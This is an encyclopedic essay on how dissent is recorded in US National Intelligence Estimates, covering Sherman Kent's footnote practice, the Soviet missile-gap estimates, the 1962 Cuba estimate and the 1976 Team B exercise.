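# Minority reports, dissent footnotes and competitive analysis in intelligence estimates

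## How intelligence estimates are written and how dissent enters them

Governments regularly need judgments on things nobody can know for certain, such as how many missiles a rival will build, whether a foreign state is working on a bomb, or how its neighbours would react to a shipment of arms. They usually ask several groups of experts for one joint answer. The experts often disagree, and someone has to decide whether and how to tell the reader. Minority reports, dissenting footnotes and competitive analysis (giving a second team the same evidence to analyse separately, then comparing the results) are ways to record the disagreement.

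In the United States the single answer usually takes the form of a National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. The Council on Foreign Relations' guide *National Intelligence Estimates*, from about 2008, ranks it as the intelligence community's most authoritative written assessment. The community includes the CIA, the intelligence branches of the military services, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) and about a dozen other agencies. In an estimate, unlike a report, the writers go beyond the evidence to make judgments about what they cannot see or what has not happened yet.

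Senior civilian and military officials and the chairs of congressional committees can request an estimate. The finished text goes out in the name of one person. Until 2005 that was the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who also ran the CIA, and since then it has been the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Jay Clayton held that post in November 2026, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

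### The rule of 20 October 1950

The classic inside account of how estimates are produced is *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976). Sherman Kent, a former history professor, led the CIA's Office of National Estimates from January 1952 to the end of 1967. He credits the system to General Walter Bedell Smith, who became Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) on 7 October 1950.

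Smith took over an estimating system that barely worked. *The DCI's Role in Producing Strategic Intelligence Estimates* (Price, 1980), which draws on more than fifty interviews, describes military services that withheld raw intelligence from the young CIA. The first estimate of Soviet military aims and capabilities took two years to finish, and some estimates were never formally issued because the Pentagon would not concur. The wartime system had a different fault, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had refused to allow "split papers" and every text had to be one that all the services could sign.

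On 20 October Smith read a memorandum to the heads of the other agencies, who met as the Intelligence Advisory Committee. Under his reading of the law, the estimate was the director's own. The other agencies could argue with him, but even together they could not outvote him or move his view into a footnote. He could not make them concur either, and an agency head who rejected the text could state a different judgment in a footnote.

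Smith's deputy, William Jackson, had written in the memorandum that final approval should rest on the collective "responsibility" of the agency heads. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, objected that the responsibility was the director's alone, and Smith read out "judgment" instead.

Both parts of the rule already existed on paper. A directive of February 1946 had told the CIA's predecessor to note any substantial dissent, and earlier directives had made the director responsible for national intelligence. But Smith was a four-star general who had been Eisenhower's chief of staff, and he could get other generals to accept it.

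Kent thought that the director's authority and the right to dissent depended on each other. If the director had to negotiate every controversial estimate until everyone accepted it, the results would be platitudes. If he forced his text on the others, they would rebel and the common enterprise would fall apart. Footnotes let him keep the text fairly clear while the dissenters stayed in the system. Smith told his colleagues that he was willing, though not eager, to publish an estimate from which every one of them dissented. They took a while to accept this. In the early years, representatives of three agencies who agreed with one another would sometimes claim that theirs was the majority view and that the CIA's belonged in the footnote, but Kent's office always refused.

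An unusual test of the rule came in February 1956, under Smith's successor, Allen Dulles, when the committee considered how the Arab states would respond if the United States sent arms to Israel. Dulles's own staff and all the other agency heads expected strong and united opposition. Dulles thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst reaction if the shipment was moderate and largely defensive. Under the rule, the majority's view should have gone into a footnote. Dulles instead invited the others to set it out in paragraph 5 and put his own view in paragraph 6. The United States never sent the shipment, so neither prediction was tested.

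### From request to agreed text

Kent's office could manage about fifty estimates a year, though in some crisis years it produced more than seventy. Its senior members planned the programme with representatives of the other agencies, and the chairman spent much of this stage turning suggestions down. The annual papers on Soviet forces had to be ready by November or December, in time for the defence budget.

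For each topic the office wrote terms of reference, which fixed the scope, the period and the questions to answer. By convention, when the question was how others would react to an American action, policymakers had to specify the action. In 1965, however, the director, Admiral William Raborn, supplied the courses of action himself. Several agency heads objected, and the Secretary of State eventually rewrote the courses of action.

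The agencies then sent in written contributions. During the 1950s INR provided most of the political material, and the military services provided the figures on weapons. Price found that until late 1956 the Army, Navy and Air Force drafted the sections on Soviet forces and the CIA mostly edited them. By 1957 the CIA was writing the main text itself and the services were putting their objections in footnotes, so which opinion counted as the dissent depended partly on which agency wrote the draft. This arrangement lasted two decades.

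A small staff drafted the estimates under the Board of National Estimates, which had about a dozen senior members with no administrative duties. On the Board, Kent campaigned for clearer wording about probability. In March 1951 an estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". When Kent's colleagues said what odds they had meant, one put them at 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another at 20 to 80, and the rest somewhere in between. They had all approved the same sentence, so readers could not tell that they disagreed. Kent and a colleague then drew up a table in which "probable" meant a chance of about 75 per cent and "almost certain" about 93. The vocabulary was adopted only gradually and never became a fixed rule.

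The Board's draft next went to the agencies, whose representatives met to go through it paragraph by paragraph, a process intelligence officers call coordination. The best representatives arrived with the Board's wording crossed out and their own typed in, and many of their corrections caused no dispute. An average estimate took six to eight weeks, and the major papers on the Soviet Union took six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, an officer wrote a draft in about half an hour, and the agency heads agreed on a text before midnight. Kent thought such haste particularly hurt dissent, because nobody had time to make the dissenters state their objections clearly.

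The last stage was a meeting of the agency heads, chaired by the director, with no formal vote. Price's interviews show how much depended on the chairman. Under Richard Helms, in the Johnson years, the meetings typically lasted forty-five minutes. In 1975, William Colby held a separate conference of more than six hours to hear the differences. In 1963, under John McCone, the agencies disagreed over new Soviet installations on the Tallinn Line. CIA analysts thought they were a defence against aircraft, while the Army thought they were the beginnings of a defence against missiles. McCone sided with the Army and had the text rewritten. The CIA's analysts had no right to a footnote, so an assessment close to theirs appeared only in the dissents of the Navy and the State Department. A year later the CIA analysts persuaded McCone that he had been wrong.

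### Taking a footnote

Every representative fought to avoid a footnote, which was, in Kent's words, "the very last place he wanted to be". The chairman would weigh how much the point mattered, how firmly the representative held to it and whether the representative's chief would raise it again at the final meeting. He looked for wording both could accept if the matter was small, but on a large one he tried to isolate the difference and get the other side to write it as a dissent. Some representatives fought for opinions they did not share because a powerful desk in their department held them. Kent's colleagues joked about awarding these representatives a Tiger Medal.

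Dissenters largely chose the wording of their own footnotes. One director remarked that a footnote could be the Lord's Prayer. By custom, though, a long dissent could not appear in full beside the short conclusions at the front of an estimate, and dissenters were not to boast of having been right before or question the sanity of those who supported the text. When one dissenter did question their sanity, Dulles threatened to write a footnote to the footnote. In 1962 Roger Hilsman, the head of INR, dissented from an entire estimate on Laos and explained why in almost a thousand words. Footnotes identified dissenters only by official title until 1965, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked who "this nameless dissenter" was, and Raborn began printing names.

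The directors had more control than the remark about the Lord's Prayer suggests. Price reports that Smith overruled dissents he thought badly reasoned, and that Helms kept the Air Force intelligence chief's views on Soviet civil defence out of a summary until the early 1970s. Factions inside the CIA could not dissent. The Board settled on one CIA position, typically before discussing the draft with the Pentagon agencies.

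Kent was sceptical of agencies' motives for dissenting. Some footnotes seemed to be driven by that year's budget. When the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it objected to any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in building one. The Navy, whose job was to stop supplies reaching South Vietnam by sea, dissented from even the mildest hint that some were getting through. INR sometimes defended State Department policy. Kent was himself a party to these disputes, and he admitted that his side was fallible too. He also accepted that some dissenters had no apparent motive except that they didn't believe the text.

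He also valued the footnote because it kept disputes inside the system. An Air Force general once interrupted a briefing to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with a finding about Soviet forces. Eisenhower asked whether the objection was in a footnote. It was not, and Dulles had never heard of it. Eisenhower had Dulles withdraw the paper and take it back to the agencies, where only the Air Force accepted the general's view, and the objection then went into a footnote.

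Robert Carlin, who ran INR's Northeast Asia division from 1989 to 2002, described the etiquette from the dissenters' side in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*. An agency "takes" a footnote, and others may "join" it. Analysts threaten this freely, but their superiors back down, because a footnote looks like bad manners and a string of them looks like whining. Many prefer to keep quiet and hope INR will object for them. The absence of a footnote is therefore weak evidence that an agency agreed. Because space is short, many dissenters write only that the evidence does not support the text, and leave out what they believe instead.

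Carlin also described a way of getting rid of a dissent without answering it. Suppose a draft states that a country is about to deploy a long-range missile, and INR writes a footnote saying there is no evidence of this. The drafters then soften their sentence to say that the country "could" deploy one. The footnote now seems to dispute a claim the draft doesn't make, and INR has to drop it at the final clearance meeting, though the two sides still disagree about the missile. Carlin gave no actual example, but implied with a joke that this happens. Kent, writing about an earlier period, conceded a milder practice, in which chairmen made crisp sentences less sharp to bring in possible dissenters whose views were close to the text.

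### After the Board

By the early 1970s critics in the Pentagon and the White House thought the Board had become inbred. Many of its members had risen from its own staff, and by 1973 none represented the military. James Schlesinger, director for five months that year, decided to abolish it, and his successor, Colby, did so. The Office of National Estimates closed on 1 November 1973. Colby replaced it with eleven National Intelligence Officers, each with one assistant and each answering to him for a region or a subject. He told Price that the Board had isolated the director from the "true believer". He also wanted other agencies to write more of the drafts and one identifiable person to be responsible for each paper.

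The National Intelligence Council (NIC), created in 1979, brought these officers together. It is still responsible for estimates and is now part of the DNI's office. The procedure is still recognisably Kent's, with terms of reference, a lead drafter, a coordination session and a final meeting of agency heads under the director. According to the Council on Foreign Relations guide, it also includes a check of sources by the CIA's clandestine service and, since 2006, a deliberate effort to show where agencies differ and why.

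### The forms of recorded disagreement

The footnote is only one way to record a disagreement. The forms differ in who writes the dissent and where the reader finds it.

- A footnote, or alternative view, is a passage in which a named agency or official departs from a particular judgment in the main text. The main text keeps its standing as the official answer.
- Separate texts put two judgments side by side in the body of the document, as Dulles did in 1956.
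- A rival team gets the same evidence as the official analysts and writes its own assessment, for someone else to compare with theirs.
- An outside commission consists of people from beyond the agencies, who examine the question or the agencies' work on it and publish findings under their own names.
- A red team has the task of attacking a judgment or reasoning as an adversary would. Like a devil's advocate, its members may not believe the case they make.
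- A personal appendix is a statement that one member of a panel signs and attaches to the panel's report.
- A list of agency positions states which agencies hold which view, often with each one's level of confidence, and may leave the reader with no single official answer.

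## Counting Soviet missiles: agency footnotes from 1957 to 1962

In August 1957 the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. For the next four years American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many of these missiles it would deploy. Their estimates were much too high, and in the 1960 presidential campaign John Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a "missile gap." The government has since declassified the estimates with most of their footnotes, so readers can follow each agency's number from year to year.

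### Estimating without sites

The agencies knew a fair amount about the missile from its test flights, but they could not find a base for it, so they began with what they thought Soviet planners would need. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a February 1960 estimate that the State Department later published, they calculated how many missiles it would take to deter the United States or to blunt an American attack by striking first. After allowing for the difficulty of building launchers quickly, they estimated that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They warned that the calculations were very sensitive to guesses about the missile's performance and future American forces.

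By August they had given up on that method because the results varied too much to be a reliable guide, as they explained in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, also in the State Department's collection. They had re-examined all the evidence and found no troops in training and no launch site they could positively identify, apart from the test range. Instead, they drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, and each agency chose the one it thought nearest the truth. *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1960-1965* (1960), a later estimate released by the CIA, gives the figures. Programme A meant 150 launchers by mid-1961 and 400 by mid-1963, programme B meant 200 and 700, and programme C meant 50 and 200.

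The table shows how many launchers each agency expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961. The September 1961 column gives the strength at that date, except for the Air Force's figure, which is for mid-1961.

| | Feb 1960 | Aug and Dec 1960 | June 1961 | Sept 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text or director | 140–200 | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | at least 120 | about 50 |
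| State Department (INR) | towards 200 | close to 200 | 75–125 | no dissent |
| Joint Staff | towards 200 | upper part of 150–200 | no dissent | no dissent |
| Army and Navy | about 140 | 50 | "a few" | no dissent |

### Why they disagreed

The Air Force reasoned from Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief believed that the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to force their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power, and would build whatever that took. In February 1960 his figure for mid-1961 was still within the range the others accepted, but he dissented on later years, expecting 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 where the main text had 350 to 450. He argued that nobody could find the bases because of secrecy and patchy coverage. In the June 1961 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, which the CIA has released, he counted 10 to 15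 operational complexes and about 20 more suspect areas. He wrote that if some of these proved to be mistakes, others would undoubtedly turn up to replace them, so almost no negative finding could have counted against his argument.

The Army treated the failure to find the expected bases as evidence in itself. Its intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient, and that this led to "unrealistic overestimation". In December 1960 he calculated that programme A required about 210 launchers to be in some phase of development already, even if each took only a year to build. He thought they took at least eighteen months, in which case the Soviet Union should have started at least 150 by early 1960. Programme B required 320 on the one-year assumption and more than 450 on his. He argued that American intelligence could not reasonably have missed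 construction on that scale, and put the real programme at the level of C "and perhaps even less". The Navy also chose C, adding that the Soviet Union would not have enough nuclear explosive for programme B as well as its other weapons.

INR and the Joint Staff thought Soviet planners would consider a large force in 1961 worth the effort, because the United States did not yet have many missiles at sea or in hardened sites. The Joint Staff's intelligence director also called programme C, the lowest of the three programmes and the one that turned out to be nearest the truth, "unwarranted for inclusion in this document".

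The choice of programme mattered to American defence planners. Under either A or B, Soviet missiles could threaten the air bases of the American nuclear bomber force from the start of 1961. Under C, they could devastate the largest cities at some point that year, but the agencies did not say they could pose a comparable threat to the bombers.

In June 1961 INR objected on other grounds. It wanted the estimate to state the most likely Soviet force as well as the largest possible one, which it put at 200 launchers. It argued that policymakers had to prepare for what was possible, and that giving them only a probable range did them a disservice.

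### The revision of September 1961

In May, CIA analysts had already cut their figure for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100 in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and noted that a rigid reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50. The main text adopted this range in June. By then the Army and the Navy estimated only "a few". They pointed out that the missile weighed about twice as much as the American Atlas, used fuel that could not stay in its tanks, and depended on railways. Building launchers for it was a major undertaking, and the Soviet Union had probably not finished even a prototype launch site at its test range until late 1960 or early 1961.

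Satellite photographs then settled most of the argument. The State Department's published text of the next estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), still has its sources blacked out, but the CIA reprinted the estimate in a collection of documents on its satellite programme. The agencies now believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM bases were most likely, and many of the suspected areas were empty. They listed five confirmed or possible complexes, two in places nobody had suspected. They put the force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth for some months. Much as the Army and the Navy had written in June, they thought the first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and the Soviet leaders were waiting for a smaller one.

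Only the Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. Historians now usually count four at Plesetsk, in north-west Russia, plus the pads at the test range.

### Who was closest, and why

From August 1960 the Army and Navy estimates were the closest to the actual number, though six months earlier both services had put the figure at about 140. They do not seem to have had better evidence than the other agencies. All the agencies took part in the same reviews and differed mainly in how much weight they gave to a search that had found nothing.

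Budgets may have influenced the agencies' footnotes. Price records that critics often accused the military services of inflating estimates of Soviet weapons to suit their spending plans, and that Truman and Eisenhower shared the worry. The accusation fits the Air Force, which would have received much of the money for matching a large Soviet missile force. But the Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to prefer low numbers. The same pattern appeared in February 1960, when the Air Force expected more Soviet heavy bombers in later years than the main text did and the Army expected fewer. INR had no missiles to buy, yet it was nearly as wrong as the Air Force. Knowing an agency's motive therefore doesn't show whether its footnote was right.

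The Army's footnote was better because other people could check it. It stated how many launchers should be under construction, how long each would take to build, and why American intelligence should have seen them, so better photographs could prove it right or wrong, as they did within a year.

An official who read the December 1960 estimate would have seen figures from 50 to 200 missiles and an admission that there was too little direct evidence to establish the scale of the programme. The official could have inferred that the numbers came largely from theories about Soviet intentions and that even the director's 150 was not a measurement. The footnotes showed that the agencies disagreed, but the real number was below their whole range. Even programme C assumed that the Soviet Union meant to deploy its first missile in quantity, and only the Army's phrase "perhaps even less" allowed for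 a lower figure.

### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

The agencies had done better on medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. The 1961 photographs supported their figure of 250 to 300 launchers. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles of this class to Cuba, from where they could reach the United States.

At the end of August, American U-2 spy planes photographed new anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba, and Hilsman, the head of INR, asked for a special estimate. The Intelligence Board, the committee of agency heads, approved CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), or SNIE 85-3-62, on 19 September. The agencies judged that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They agreed that it would gain a considerable military advantage by installing medium-range missiles there, but thought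 this incompatible with Soviet practice and a submarine base more likely. On 14 October a U-2 photographed medium-range missile sites in Cuba.

No agency appears to have dissented from the estimate. Kent, whose office drafted it, later reprinted its conclusions about Soviet aims, and they carry no footnote. The only doubter he mentioned was "a notable among us", whom an editor identified as the director, John McCone.

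Richard Lehman's internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), describes how McCone raised the possibility of medium-range missiles at a meeting on 10 August and again on 21 August with the Secretaries of State and Defense. He briefed President Kennedy the next day. From 30 August he was on his honeymoon in France, while his deputy, General Marshall Carter, acted for him. The rest of the argument took place by cable, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises it day by day. McCone could not see why the Soviet Union would build such costly air defences unless it wanted to stop American planes from photographing something else. On 10 September he suggested that the Board of National Estimates study the motives behind them. Carter replied the next day that the Board still thought other explanations more reasonable.

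Carter cabled McCone the finished conclusions on September 19. McCone objected the next day in *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, which was from him despite its published title. He wrote that a base in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a strong bargaining position in every other dispute, and that the Soviets might take an unexpected risk to get one.

Under Smith's rule McCone could have insisted on his own view, as he did a year later over the Tallinn Line, or set it beside the others', as Dulles had in 1956. But McCone was abroad, and his objection arrived after the paper had gone out. In his cables, as the State Department's editors summarise them, he asked for study and more flights but did not order a change to the text. The estimate therefore went out in his name, and readers couldn't have known from the text that he disagreed with it. Senior officials did know his opinion, because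 they had heard it in August. According to Carter's conversation with Hilsman on 16 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that morning that McCone had alerted them. But the written estimate raised the danger, judged it unlikely and recorded no one as believing in it, whereas the missile estimates had at least included the low figure and the Army's reasons for it.

McCone had no direct evidence for his guess that the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were there to protect longer-range ones. The Soviet Union was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, so their arrival in Cuba did not show that longer-range missiles would follow. But Lehman later found that the Cuban sites stood around the areas chosen for the longer-range missiles, which supports McCone's guess.

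### Kent's defence

In 1964 Kent defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, a classified article for intelligence officers. He conceded that it "came down on the wrong side", but thought any estimating system would sometimes make this kind of error. The CIA's inspector general had found eight reports from Cuba that could relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that reports from people on the ground were false. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the Soviet record of caution, and Kent thought Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote. He saw some vindication in the outcome, because the United States had reacted as his analysts expected.

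He also rejected the remedies that critics proposed. He argued that if analysts always reported the worst an enemy could do, their readers would stop listening or panic. He scorned red teams, and described one in which former Communists produced impeccably Marxist solutions that no Soviet leader would have considered.

Kent's case is strong on the evidence but weaker on the reasoning. He found it hard to blame his analysts for not following the Soviet line of thought, but McCone had come close to it at the time. McCone did not need to assume that Khrushchev was irrational, only that the gain might seem worth the risk. The Board considered and rejected this argument, and the estimate would have been more useful if it had recorded that.

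Kent came close to conceding this when he asked why nobody had revised the paper in early October, as new reports came in. He thought the reports justified, at most, softer wording and a sentence or two to flag a new uncertainty. That would have left "a better record on paper", but he doubted it would have pushed the government into urgent action. After hearing McCone's warnings in August, Kennedy did at least ask for a continuing count of Soviet equipment in Cuba and a study of what missiles there would mean.

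## Team B, 1976: outside experts against the official estimate

After overestimating Soviet missiles during the missile gap, American intelligence agencies began to underestimate them. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,254, and the United States had just over a thousand. Critics began to say that the agencies played down the Soviet threat out of habit. In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence let three panels of outsiders use the agencies' secret evidence to write their own assessments. The best known of these panels, Team B, has been the standard example of competitive analysis ever since, and people still argue about whether it corrected the estimates or distorted them.

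### Pressures on the estimates

The agencies had been under political pressure for years, not all of it in the same direction. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian of Russia who led the panel, describes one side of it in *Team B* (Pipes, 1986). People in the agencies had told him that the Nixon White House began to interfere in 1969 and 1970. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had staked their reputations on détente, an easing of relations with the Soviet Union that included the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They did not dictate conclusions, but they wanted the estimates to stick to hardware and leave out what Kissinger called "talmudic" argument. Pipes thought that, as a result, analysts' opinions about Soviet motives got into the text disguised as facts about weapons.

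Other officials wanted the threat to look larger. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird publicly warned that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. A paragraph in the draft of that year's estimate called this highly unlikely. The director, Richard Helms, cut it after an aide to Laird pointed out that it contradicted the Secretary. INR put the paragraph back as a footnote, so readers saw a judgment from the director's draft as another agency's dissent.

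Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines politicization as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. He finds it under Nixon and his successor, Gerald Ford, and attributes it to domestic politics. Leaders committed to a controversial policy want the agencies to back it publicly, because people assume the agencies know secrets nobody else does.

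### From Colby's refusal to Bush's consent

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of business executives, scientists, retired officers and former officials, reviewed the agencies' work for the president. Its members included Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed to Ford that the National Security Council run a "competitive analysis". The Board believed that the estimates had understated the progress of Soviet weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Director William Colby, with the unanimous support of the agency heads, answered that the Board should first examine an estimate already under way and then decide what to do.

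The Board examined it, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976, this time proposing that the director himself run the exercise. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed. The CIA had just weakened the agencies' position by roughly doubling its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went on defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. An internal review of past estimates on three subjects, ordered by Colby, weakened it further. The Board's executive secretary, Lionel Olmer, recalled that the review was so damning that Bush had no choice but to agree. Politics may have helped as well, since Ford was fighting for the Republican nomination that spring against Ronald Reagan, who attacked détente.

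The Board and Bush settled the rules by June. The three panels took the same subjects as Colby's review:

- whether Soviet air defences could stop low-flying American bombers
- how accurate Soviet missiles were
- what the Soviet Union meant to achieve with its strategic forces

Each panel would see the same evidence as the agencies' analysts, work separately from them, exchange drafts with them in the autumn and then meet them to argue. Team A, the official side, was the group already writing that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces, NIE 11-3/8. The estimate covered far more questions than the panels did, and Team A's members disagreed among themselves about many of those questions.

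### Choosing the panel on objectives

The CIA easily filled the two technical panels. For the third, it approached two people before Pipes. Kissinger, then Secretary of State, would not release one of them, and the other declined. Pipes had little experience of government and considered this an advantage. He took two names from a list the CIA gave him and proposed nine more, and the agency accepted seven of them. His ten-member panel included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense; Daniel Graham, a general who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the arms control agency.

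The Senate committee later found that Board members had taken an active part in choosing the outsiders. Pipes replied that he had never met any Board members before and had chosen the panel himself, with the director's approval. In the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B stated that its members were deliberately chosen from people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated, and no panel was assigned to look for a case that they were less so.

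Pipes asked the CIA whether his group should act as judges or advocates. He recalled being told to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official view. At their first meeting, the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They had twelve weeks. Kent, long retired, was one of the experts who briefed them.

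### The argument about Soviet aims

Team B first criticized the analysts' method. Satellites and listening posts showed what the Soviet Union was building but not why, and analysts could not assess a weapon without some idea of its purpose. Pipes gave the example of a man buying a knife, which means one thing if he is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. Team B argued that the analysts had avoided the question of purpose and so had unknowingly assumed that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, a mistake usually called mirror-imaging.

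Many American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a country needs enough weapons to devastate its enemy after absorbing an attack, and gains nothing from having more. Team B found that the estimates tacitly attributed the same outlook to Soviet leaders. They assumed that these leaders armed out of fear, mostly reacted to American programmes, would slow down once they caught up and would rather spend the money on civilians. Team B found little evidence in the estimates for these assumptions.

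Team B formed its own view of Soviet strategy from Soviet military writing and Russian history. Soviet writers treated nuclear weapons as instruments of policy that a country might have to use, and discussed how to win with them. Team B also argued that Russia had invaded others more often than it had been invaded. Soviet theorists judged their position by the "correlation of forces", which included economics, politics and morale as well as weapons, and taught that a country should act boldly when the correlation was in its favour. Team B therefore concluded that past Soviet caution was a sign of weakness and would fade as the country grew stronger.

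Ten short papers applied this argument to particular programmes. Team B pointed to more than 700 Soviet facilities hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for military command, and to a growing civil defence effort. It accused the estimators of looking at each programme separately, finding none decisive, and overlooking their combined effect. It concluded that the Soviet leaders were seeking the greatest superiority they could get, including the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

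Team B also suspected political bias. In 1967 the estimators expected cost to limit Soviet missile defences. By 1971 that argument had disappeared from the estimates, and Team B saw no new evidence that explained the change. The change did match the course of American policy on missile defence and the arms talks. Team B called this "a strong circumstantial case" that politics had influenced the intelligence, though elsewhere it stopped short of saying that anyone had ordered a particular judgment.

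Pipes's panel also disagreed internally about Soviet aims. At a meeting in September, Graham argued that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a by-product. John Vogt, a retired Air Force general, thought the Soviet leaders would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. Pipes recalled that the final part of the text seemed for a while to need separate majority and minority statements. After repeated editing the panel agreed on one version, which did not show that members had differed on this point.

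### The confrontation and the leaks

The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, left the opening to his junior staff. In Pipes's account, a Team B member's question silenced the first speaker, and Stoertz had to step in. The Senate committee also thought it a mistake to send fairly junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. The technical panels' meetings went better, and both sides made concessions.

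Pipes believed that the meeting made the CIA rewrite its paper. When both sides presented their findings to the Board on 2 December, he was astonished to hear Team A agree with him on all essential points. Stoertz denied this in a letter to *Commentary*, which had published Pipes's article. He wrote that the estimates had grown gloomier each year in the mid-1970s as evidence of the Soviet build-up accumulated, and that the 1976 text adopted some valid points from the panels but not their views. Team B's own text gives Stoertz some support, since it quotes the 1975 estimate, which already raised the "elusive question" of whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority.

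The *Boston Globe* described the exercise on 20 October, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page on 26 December. The committee rejected the press's claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Jimmy Carter, who had promised to cut defence spending and pursue a second SALT treaty, was about to become president, and many commentators assumed that somebody was trying to limit his choices. Kissinger called the affair an attempt to sabotage the treaty.

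Nobody established who was responsible for the leaks. The CIA minutes for 2 December show that Team B's members wanted more people to read their report. Pipes suggested publishing articles or using the Freedom of Information Act, and Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would discredit them. Pipes spoke to the *Times*, but wrote that he did so only after its reporter had interviewed Bush and a senior CIA official, Richard Lehman, who encouraged him to talk.

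### What the agencies conceded

In February 1977 the staff who oversaw the agencies for the director checked Team B's critique against the estimates since 1960. Their draft, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), concluded that the charge of mirror-imaging "is sustained". The estimators had assumed that Soviet planners wanted assured destruction and would settle for rough parity. Material already in the files showed that the Soviet military had considered assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers also found supporting analysis for only about half the comparisons of American and Soviet strength that they checked.

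The reviewers blamed this on a shortage of experts on Soviet thinking, who rarely had time for the documents, and on a lack of demand. Policymakers asked for hard facts, and officials at the State Department and the National Security Council showed no interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy. The reviewers doubted that the estimators had colluded with policymakers. The low forecasts of the late 1960s had rested on reasons that seemed sound at the time, such as the age of the missiles then going into service.

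They criticized Team B's own view of Soviet aims just as strongly, calling it "asserted, not documented". They had hoped a team with such strong convictions would use the evidence to build a well-referenced case, but thought it had not done so.

### The Senate's judgment and three senators' objections

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It supported the idea of outside review and approved of how the technical panels had worked. Its main criticism was that Pipes's panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so its conclusion was never in doubt. It also complained that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to parts of the new one, as the Board and the director had agreed. The committee wanted future reviews to include experts with varied opinions, and estimates to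 state the assumptions and evidence behind each side of a disagreement.

Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, thought this too mild. He called the exercise camouflage for an effort to force a bleaker estimate. He argued that agencies already had the right to dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department did. In his opinion, the outsiders had intimidated the analysts whose views were more balanced.

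Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, defended the one-sided selection. He argued that if the purpose was to learn why the estimates had been too low, it made sense to ask people who had thought so all along. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, would have recruited sceptics of the missile gap.

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, attacked the committee's decision not to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody could measure the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He also complained that for years the agencies had confined gloomier opinions to "little footnotes" and had only recently let dissenters set out their views in parallel text.

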